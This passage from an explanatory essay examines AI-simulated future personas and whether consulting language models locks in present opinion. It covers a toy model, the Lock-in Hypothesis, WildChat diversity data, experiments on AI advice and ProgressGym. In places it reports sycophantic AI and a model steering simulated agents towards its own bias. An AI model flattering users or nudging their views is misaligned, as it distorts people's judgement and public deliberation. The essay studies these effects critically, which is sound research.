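Designers of such encounters can reply that the encounters don't need to be accurate because they are meant to provoke thought. EU Policy Lab calls its futures "relational, rather than predictive" and hopes to cause "productive discomfort". Pace, Bruno and Schwarz (2025), in *Personas in Scenario Building*, point out that product designers base personas on data about present users, while foresight personas are based on speculation about possible and desirable worlds. Foresight personas are meant to widen how people today picture the future.

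This is a good defence as long as the persona's opinion carries no weight of its own. If a character from 2040 complains that the underground shelters flood, engineers can inspect the plans, and it doesn't matter who raised the problem. The defence applies especially clearly to *Letters from Future Self* (2025), in which young adults exploring careers described the job, home and personality they expected to have in three years, and a model wrote to them as that future self. The method is circular by design, but the participants supplied the expectations themselves and could easily recognise them in the replies.

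The defence fails once somebody treats the persona's preferences as evidence. Giving a simulated collaborator a vote on a board does more than provoke thought, and so does reporting how many simulated citizens approve of a road. Other uses may or may not treat the persona's preferences as evidence. In a Japanese paper on electric-vehicle design, Yaegashi and Nonoyama (2025) have AI-generated "people who do not yet exist" describe their own lives. A designer could test ideas from these accounts on drivers, or could mistake the accounts for research on future users. The Policy Lab also goes further than its defence allows when it describes visitors as experiencing the future as "testimony", because a witness can testify about 2040 only after living through it.

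It is also unclear whether the personas provoke thought better than other methods. At the Policy Lab's workshop, the silent objects helped the discussion more than the AI did, and Fulay and Roy note that nobody has compared their tool with an ordinary role-playing exercise. A water bureau could make that comparison by having half its staff interview a simulated resident of 2050 while the other half play residents of 2050 themselves. Both halves would then write proposals, and engineers who didn't know which half wrote which would judge them.

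## Whether consulting such simulations freezes opinion

A simulated panel that repeats present opinion can slow changes in opinion only if people move their own views towards its answers. Developers keep replacing their models, so the effect will last only if later models learn from the opinions people express afterwards. Pedreschi (2025) calls this mutual influence human-AI coevolution, in which people's choices become training data and the resulting models shape what people prefer next.

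### A toy model

A small model shows how the parts fit together. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let *x*(*t*) be the percentage of people who support legal rights for rivers in year *t*. Left alone, support would rise by *d* points a year. But people also consult a simulated citizen of the future, whose answer really repeats public opinion from *k* years ago, and they give that answer a weight *w* between 0 and 1. Then

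*x*(*t*+1) = (1 − *w*)(*x*(*t*) + *d*) + *w*·*x*(*t* − *k*).

Suppose support settles into a steady rise of *r* points a year. Then *x*(*t*+1) is *x*(*t*) + *r*, and *x*(*t* − *k*) is *x*(*t*) − *kr*. Putting both into the equation gives *r* = (1 − *w*)*d* − *wkr*, and so

*r* = (1 − *w*)*d* / (1 + *wk*).

With *d* = 1, *w* = 0.2 and *k* = 3, the rate is 0.8/1.6, or 0.5 points a year, half what it would be without the simulation. The table gives the rate for other weights and lags, also with *d* = 1.

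| Weight given to the simulation | No lag | Lag of 3 years | Lag of 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

A seven-year lag is realistic, since Daryani and colleagues found that Claude's picture of national values was about that far out of date.

Support still rises in every cell of the table. It stalls only if nobody retrains the model, so that its answer stays at a fixed level *m*. Support then stops rising at (1 − *w*)*d*/*w* points above *m*, where the pull back towards *m* equals the push forwards. With the same numbers, that is 4 points. If support started at *m*, it would rise by 3.6 points in the first ten years instead of 10, and by less than half a point in total after that.

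A simulation that looks ahead does not slow change if it correctly predicts the opinion people would reach next year anyway. If it overshoots by 5 points, change speeds up, and support rises by 2 points a year. Even an accurate long-range forecast can speed up change when people treat it as a view to adopt now. A correct forecast of where opinion would otherwise be in ten years is 10 points above current support, and people who gave it a weight of 0.2 would move by 2.8 points in the first year. The forecast would then turn out too low, because people had followed it.

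Nobody has measured *w* for simulated future people. A weight of 0.2 across a whole population is probably much too high for a panel that only a few officials read. If one person in a hundred gave the panel that weight, the average would be 0.002, and support would still rise by 0.99 points a year. Officials could have a larger effect through the laws they pass, but the model leaves out this effect. Most of the research on freezing is about ordinary chatbots, which reach far more people than any simulated panel from 2075.

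### Counting the same evidence repeatedly

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that conversations with language models could lead a whole population to settle on false beliefs and then resist evidence against them. In their proposed mechanism, users tell a model what they think, the developer trains the next version on what they said, and users take the new version's agreement as independent confirmation. The town council made the same mistake when it counted one opinion twice, but here the mistake repeats with each new version.

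In the formal model, one language model and *N* − 1 people try to estimate the same unknown quantity. At every step, each person takes a new, noisy measurement, which adds a constant amount to their confidence. They then combine their own estimate with the language model's, weighting each by its confidence. The language model combines the estimates of all the people, who never talk to one another. When weighting these estimates, the language model multiplies each person's confidence by λ₁, and each person multiplies the language model's confidence by λ₂.

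Suppose one measurement adds one unit of confidence. The language model takes in λ₁ of it and passes on λ₂ of that to each of the *N* − 1 people, so (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ units come back although nobody has measured anything new. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's estimate converges on the truth if this product is 1 or less, but that the group becomes certain of a wrong value if it is greater than 1. In the second case, the confidence passed back through the model grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates only at a steady pace, so the earliest measurements outweigh all the later ones.

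With 100 people, the threshold is a trust of 0.1 on each side. After ten round trips, an echo shrinks to 12% of its original size if trust is 0.09 (a product of 0.81) and grows almost sevenfold if trust is 0.11 (a product of 1.21).

Qiu and colleagues consider this a fairly weak condition, though they add that people may discount a source more as the group behind it grows. Fact-checking could also move the group back towards the truth, as could abilities that models acquire without human data. The theorem shows that the final estimate will be wrong, but not by how much. If the early measurements were good, the group might be certain of a value very close to the truth.

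The theorem is also hard to apply to values. In the theorem, the unknown quantity is a fixed fact, like the distance to the moon, whereas people in 2026 are not taking noisy measurements of what people will care about in 2075. But with values too, a group can become much more confident in its early opinions than its reasons justify.

### One hundred simulated Reddit users

Qiu and colleagues then simulated conversations instead of using equations. They ran 100 agents on GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, and gave them opinions taken from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. The four topics included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the late Supreme Court justice, had betrayed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. In each round, the agents consulted an "authority" and revised their opinions according to how far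 they had been told to trust it. The authority was the same language model, and its only information was the agents' own beliefs, though the agents took it for an expert.

On Ginsburg, the agents began in two camps, and their average opinion was near the middle of a 0-to-1 scale. After 200 rounds, they were tightly clustered around 0.9. Opinions on all four topics ended near 0.1 or 0.9, and the pattern held across eight runs.

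The two camps ended at an extreme, which is odd because an authority that simply averaged their views would have brought them to the middle. The language model may have added a bias. If so, the simulation shows opinion being steered towards that bias as well as losing variety.

Agents may also change their minds differently from people. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared six models with 391 British participants who had read Reddit comments on three topics. Five of the six models showed no systematic bias in the direction of change when given a participant's real starting opinion, but all six failed when they started from opinions they had generated themselves. They changed opinions more often than people did but by smaller amounts, and they could not rank the comments by how convincing people found them. The agents in the lock-in simulation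 started from real opinions, but from the second round on, each was revising an opinion a model had written.

Running the same agents without the authority would help, because Jang and colleagues found that simulated citizens reached much the same split when they heard nobody else. Qiu and colleagues' agents never encountered new evidence, so the results don't show whether evidence could have broken the consensus. Qiu and colleagues want simulations in which agents also encounter such evidence.

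### What ChatGPT users wrote about

The third part of the paper uses WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year through another website. After removing conversations that looked automated, Qiu and colleagues had a language model list the concepts in the rest, about 5.4 million in all. They arranged these in a tree, with closely related concepts in small clusters and small clusters inside larger ones. Their main measure takes pairs of concepts at random from users' messages and finds the smallest cluster that contains both:

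diversity = 1 − log(average of *T*/*C*) / log *T*,

where *T* is the number of concepts in the whole tree and *C* the number in that cluster. If no pair has anything in common short of the whole tree, diversity is 1. If every pair is identical, it is 0. In a tree of a million concepts, if pairs typically share a cluster of a thousand, it is 0.5. The main analysis kept only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

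If talking to chatbots narrows what people think about, the diversity of their conversations should fall over time. It fell with GPT-4 but rose with GPT-3.5-turbo. If retraining on users' data is part of the cause, the trend should also bend downwards when the website switches to a newer version of the model. On the main measure, it did at all three switches with enough data.

Qiu and colleagues then looked at the heaviest 1% of users, allowing for differences in language, date and personal habits. These users' messages were less diverse on all six measures after more updates, but the effect was statistically significant on only two. It fell just short of significance on the main measure (*p* = 0.07).

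The test around the switches assumes that other influences on users change gradually, but some, such as an election or the start of a school term, are sudden. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that such influences could distort the test's results, and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. They also do not know whether OpenAI trained on these conversations. They assume that people on this website were much like ChatGPT users in general.

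A more basic difficulty is that the measure records which subjects people raise, not what they say about them. A user who argues for abortion and one who argues against it both mention the same concept. Measured diversity would fall if users dropped most political subjects, even if they quarrelled bitterly about the rest, and would stay the same if they came to agree on everything but kept mentioning the same subjects. The WildChat results are therefore weak evidence that opinions are converging, and even weaker evidence that values have stopped changing.

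Qiu and colleagues call for randomised trials, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies. Even such trials might not settle the question soon. Researchers have studied recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos, for much longer, and reviews of that work are still inconclusive about whether the systems create echo chambers.

### Whether later models build on earlier ones

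The loop also depends on models learning from earlier models' outputs. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) studies how traits pass from one model to the next when a model's outputs enter later training. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further, so the title implies that traits mostly do not build up. But the paper also cites a 2024 theoretical result that biases in a model's starting assumptions are bound to grow under repeated training.

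If traits do not build up, the kind of runaway certainty in the theorem becomes less likely. Whether they build up matters little in the toy model, where a new version slows change just by repeating existing opinions.

Developers might weaken the loop by training models to track where a report came from. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tested this in a simulated loop of three rounds. In each round, one to three simulated people repeated an AI's conclusion back to it without adding evidence, and more of them did so when the AI was confident and trusted. The training cut drift and related errors by 65 to 77% in a Qwen model and by 79 to 91% in a Phi model. However, the simulated people were only a formula, and real people rarely mention getting an opinion from a chatbot.

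### Experiments with people

None of the experiments in this part used simulated future people. They show how people respond to AI advice, conversation or predictions in general, so they are at best a rough guide to *w*.

The largest study gives little support to the idea that AI hardens existing opinions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave AI advice to 1,500 participants in 30 kinds of decision. On average, the advice moved people away from their initial leanings. The vast majority of the experts they had surveyed did not expect this. A more sycophantic AI weakened the effect, but participants did not prefer such an AI, and leading models were not becoming more sycophantic over time.

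This is good news about individuals, because it means AI advice can change their minds. It is less clearly good for the variety of opinion in a population, since people who start on opposite sides and move towards the same advice end up closer together. That might calm a bitter dispute, but it might also reduce support for a minority view that would otherwise have spread. Qiu and colleagues cite earlier laboratory experiments in which AI reduced the diversity of opinion or amplified people's biases, though they consider those tasks unrepresentative of ordinary use.

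People can also react against a chatbot. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 participants talked with a chatbot about American defence spending. Every version of the chatbot gave the same accurate facts, but some framed them in pacifist terms and others in terms of saving public money. A single conversation shifted attitudes, and when the framing clashed with a participant's values, the shift was away from the chatbot's position. In the toy model, people who react this way have a negative weight *w*. With *w* = −0.1 and a lag of three years, support would rise by about 1.6 points a year, faster than if nobody had consulted the simulation. A simulated citizen of 2075 with obviously old-fashioned views might provoke this reaction in some listeners.

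*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) comes closest to testing whether people heed a forecast. It is based on Newcomb's problem, a decision theory puzzle. In the usual version, a predictor has already put a large sum in a closed box, but only if it expected you to take that box alone and leave a smaller, certain sum in an open one. Taking both boxes can't change what is in the closed one, yet people who believe in the predictor often leave the certain money behind. In a study of 301 people, responses differed strongly depending on whether the prediction came from an AI or a random process, but not detectably depending on whether the AI was interactive. The prediction concerned the participants' own next choice, which is very different from public values in fifty years. Still, someone who believes that the people of 2075 have already rejected cars could similarly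 stop considering a future with cars.

There is some evidence against narrowing in group discussion. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025), small groups discussed controversial political topics while an AI suggested messages. Participants who used more suggestions did not end up with groups whose views were noticeably closer to or further from their own. The correlations were −0.05 among 182 people and 0.10 among 188 who received a different kind of suggestion.

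*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) describes a design that could measure *w* for simulated future people fairly directly. Participants occupy a network of 25 positions, read their neighbours' statements on whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease, and revise their own. The neighbours may be people, AIs or a mixture, and participants are not told which. A researcher could show everyone the same statements but attribute them to present-day neighbours for half the participants and to simulated citizens of 2075 for the rest. The nearest evidence so far is the letters experiment, in which messages from a simulated person in 2050 had no detectable effect on support for climate policy.

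### ProgressGym and nine centuries of text

A year before the lock-in paper, its first author led an attempt at a remedy. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers who train AI on today's preferences also train it on today's moral blind spots. It proposes "progress alignment", in which an AI learns how values have changed and follows or anticipates the change.

To test such methods, the researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, almost all of it in English. They further trained two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 model separately on the text of each century from the 13th to the 21st, producing 18 models that stand in for the people of those centuries. They used 5,104 moral questions to score each model on 19 dimensions, then compared the models' values using cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match.

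An AI then learns from each century's stand-in, in chronological order. The table shows the three tasks and the best scores.

| Task | What the AI has to do | Best score | Maximum | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | Match the values of the current century | 7.03 | 8 | Updating |
| Predict | Match values of later centuries | 31.68 | 45 | Updating |
| Coevolve | Influence the simulated people so that they end up close to later centuries | 38.96 | 45 | Extrapolation |

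In the coevolution task, the simulated people learn from both the next century's stand-in and the AI's outputs, so an AI with outdated values can hold them back. Of the three tasks, this one comes closest to testing whether opinion freezes.

The simplest method, updating, retrains the AI on the current century's answers at every step. In the prediction task, this amounts to forecasting no change. Extrapolation extends the trend in past answers and trains the AI on the result. Qiu and colleagues combined both methods with two standard training techniques. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) first builds a separate scoring model from people's preferences, while DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the AI directly on those preferences.

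Updating with DPO, which forecasts no change, had the best score for prediction. With RLHF, extrapolation raised the best prediction score from 23.3 to 29.5, but that was still below every result with DPO. In the coevolution task, extrapolation with DPO scored 38.96, barely more than the 38.65 for updating with RLHF. Extrapolation with RLHF failed on that task because the training destroyed the model's ability to follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues, who could run only the smaller models, call the results exploratory and far from conclusive.

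The stand-ins for past people are also weak. Llama 3 was trained on modern text before any from the 13th century, and another modern model had cleaned the old texts and put them into modern English. Asked about God and the King, the 13th-century stand-in replied that "in many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God", which reads like a modern encyclopaedia. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their models have limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. The centuries hardly differ on some dimensions, so an AI could score well without learning much about change.

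No direct successor to ProgressGym appears to have been published.

### Extending a trend in moral opinion

Extrapolation's prediction for a single question is easy to work out by hand. The AI records each century's preferred answer as +1 or −1 and continues the sequence. The paper defines the method in two ways that differ by one step. The more advanced version draws a parabola through the last three centuries' answers according to the paper's theorem, but only a straight line through the last two according to its main text. The table applies both definitions to invented answers, with +1 for condemning a practice and −1 for accepting it.

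| 18th century | 19th century | 20th century | Straight line, 22nd century | Parabola, 22nd century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | +5 | +11 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −5 |

The number's sign gives the predicted answer, and its size determines how many times the training data repeats that answer, up to five. A straight line gives extra weight to a change of sides that has just happened, but never predicts a new one. The parabola can predict a change of sides, but only back to an earlier view. In the last row, it predicts that people who came to condemn a practice such as slavery in the 19th century, and still condemned it in the 20th, will accept it again in the 22nd.

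If people have accepted a practice in every century on record, both methods predict that they will go on accepting it. Progress alignment is supposed to address these blind spots. Training on the reweighted answers might still change the AI's views on other questions, so the method as a whole is less rigid than these sequences suggest. But any such change would be a side effect, and the extrapolation doesn't make it likely to be the right one.

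The approach of Qiu and colleagues assumes that later values are better, although they describe it as value-neutral, with no assumption about the direction of progress. An AI scores higher the closer it comes to the values of later centuries, so a change for the worse would count as a success, as in Ghenis's original plan. The assumption is easy to overlook when most readers prefer the values of their own century to those of the 13th. In the funding proposal *Moral Progress in AI to Prevent Premature Value Lock-in*, Qiu writes that human values have undergone "huge, continual progress" over the past millennium. Qiu is judging by present values, and people of the 13th century would probably have disagreed.

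Extrapolation removes the drag in the toy model. If the simulated citizen reports this year's opinion plus last year's rise, the steady rate returns to the full *d*. But extrapolation causes a problem when a trend reverses, as acceptance of same-sex relations did in the survey that GPT-4o failed to predict. Suppose people's own reasons would now lower support for river rights by half a point a year, while the simulation still predicts a rise of one point. With a weight of 0.2 on the simulation, support falls by only 0.2 points a year. The simulation now pulls people toward an old trend rather than an old opinion. A forecaster that revised its trend every year would mostly correct this within two years, but ProgressGym moves in steps of a century.

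Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that brand-new moral concepts have no past trend to extrapolate. They think such concepts have been a primary force in moral progress, and suggest that AI might help find them by reasoning about moral philosophy. People could then judge a proposed concept by the argument for it, without first deciding whether anyone in 2075 will believe it.
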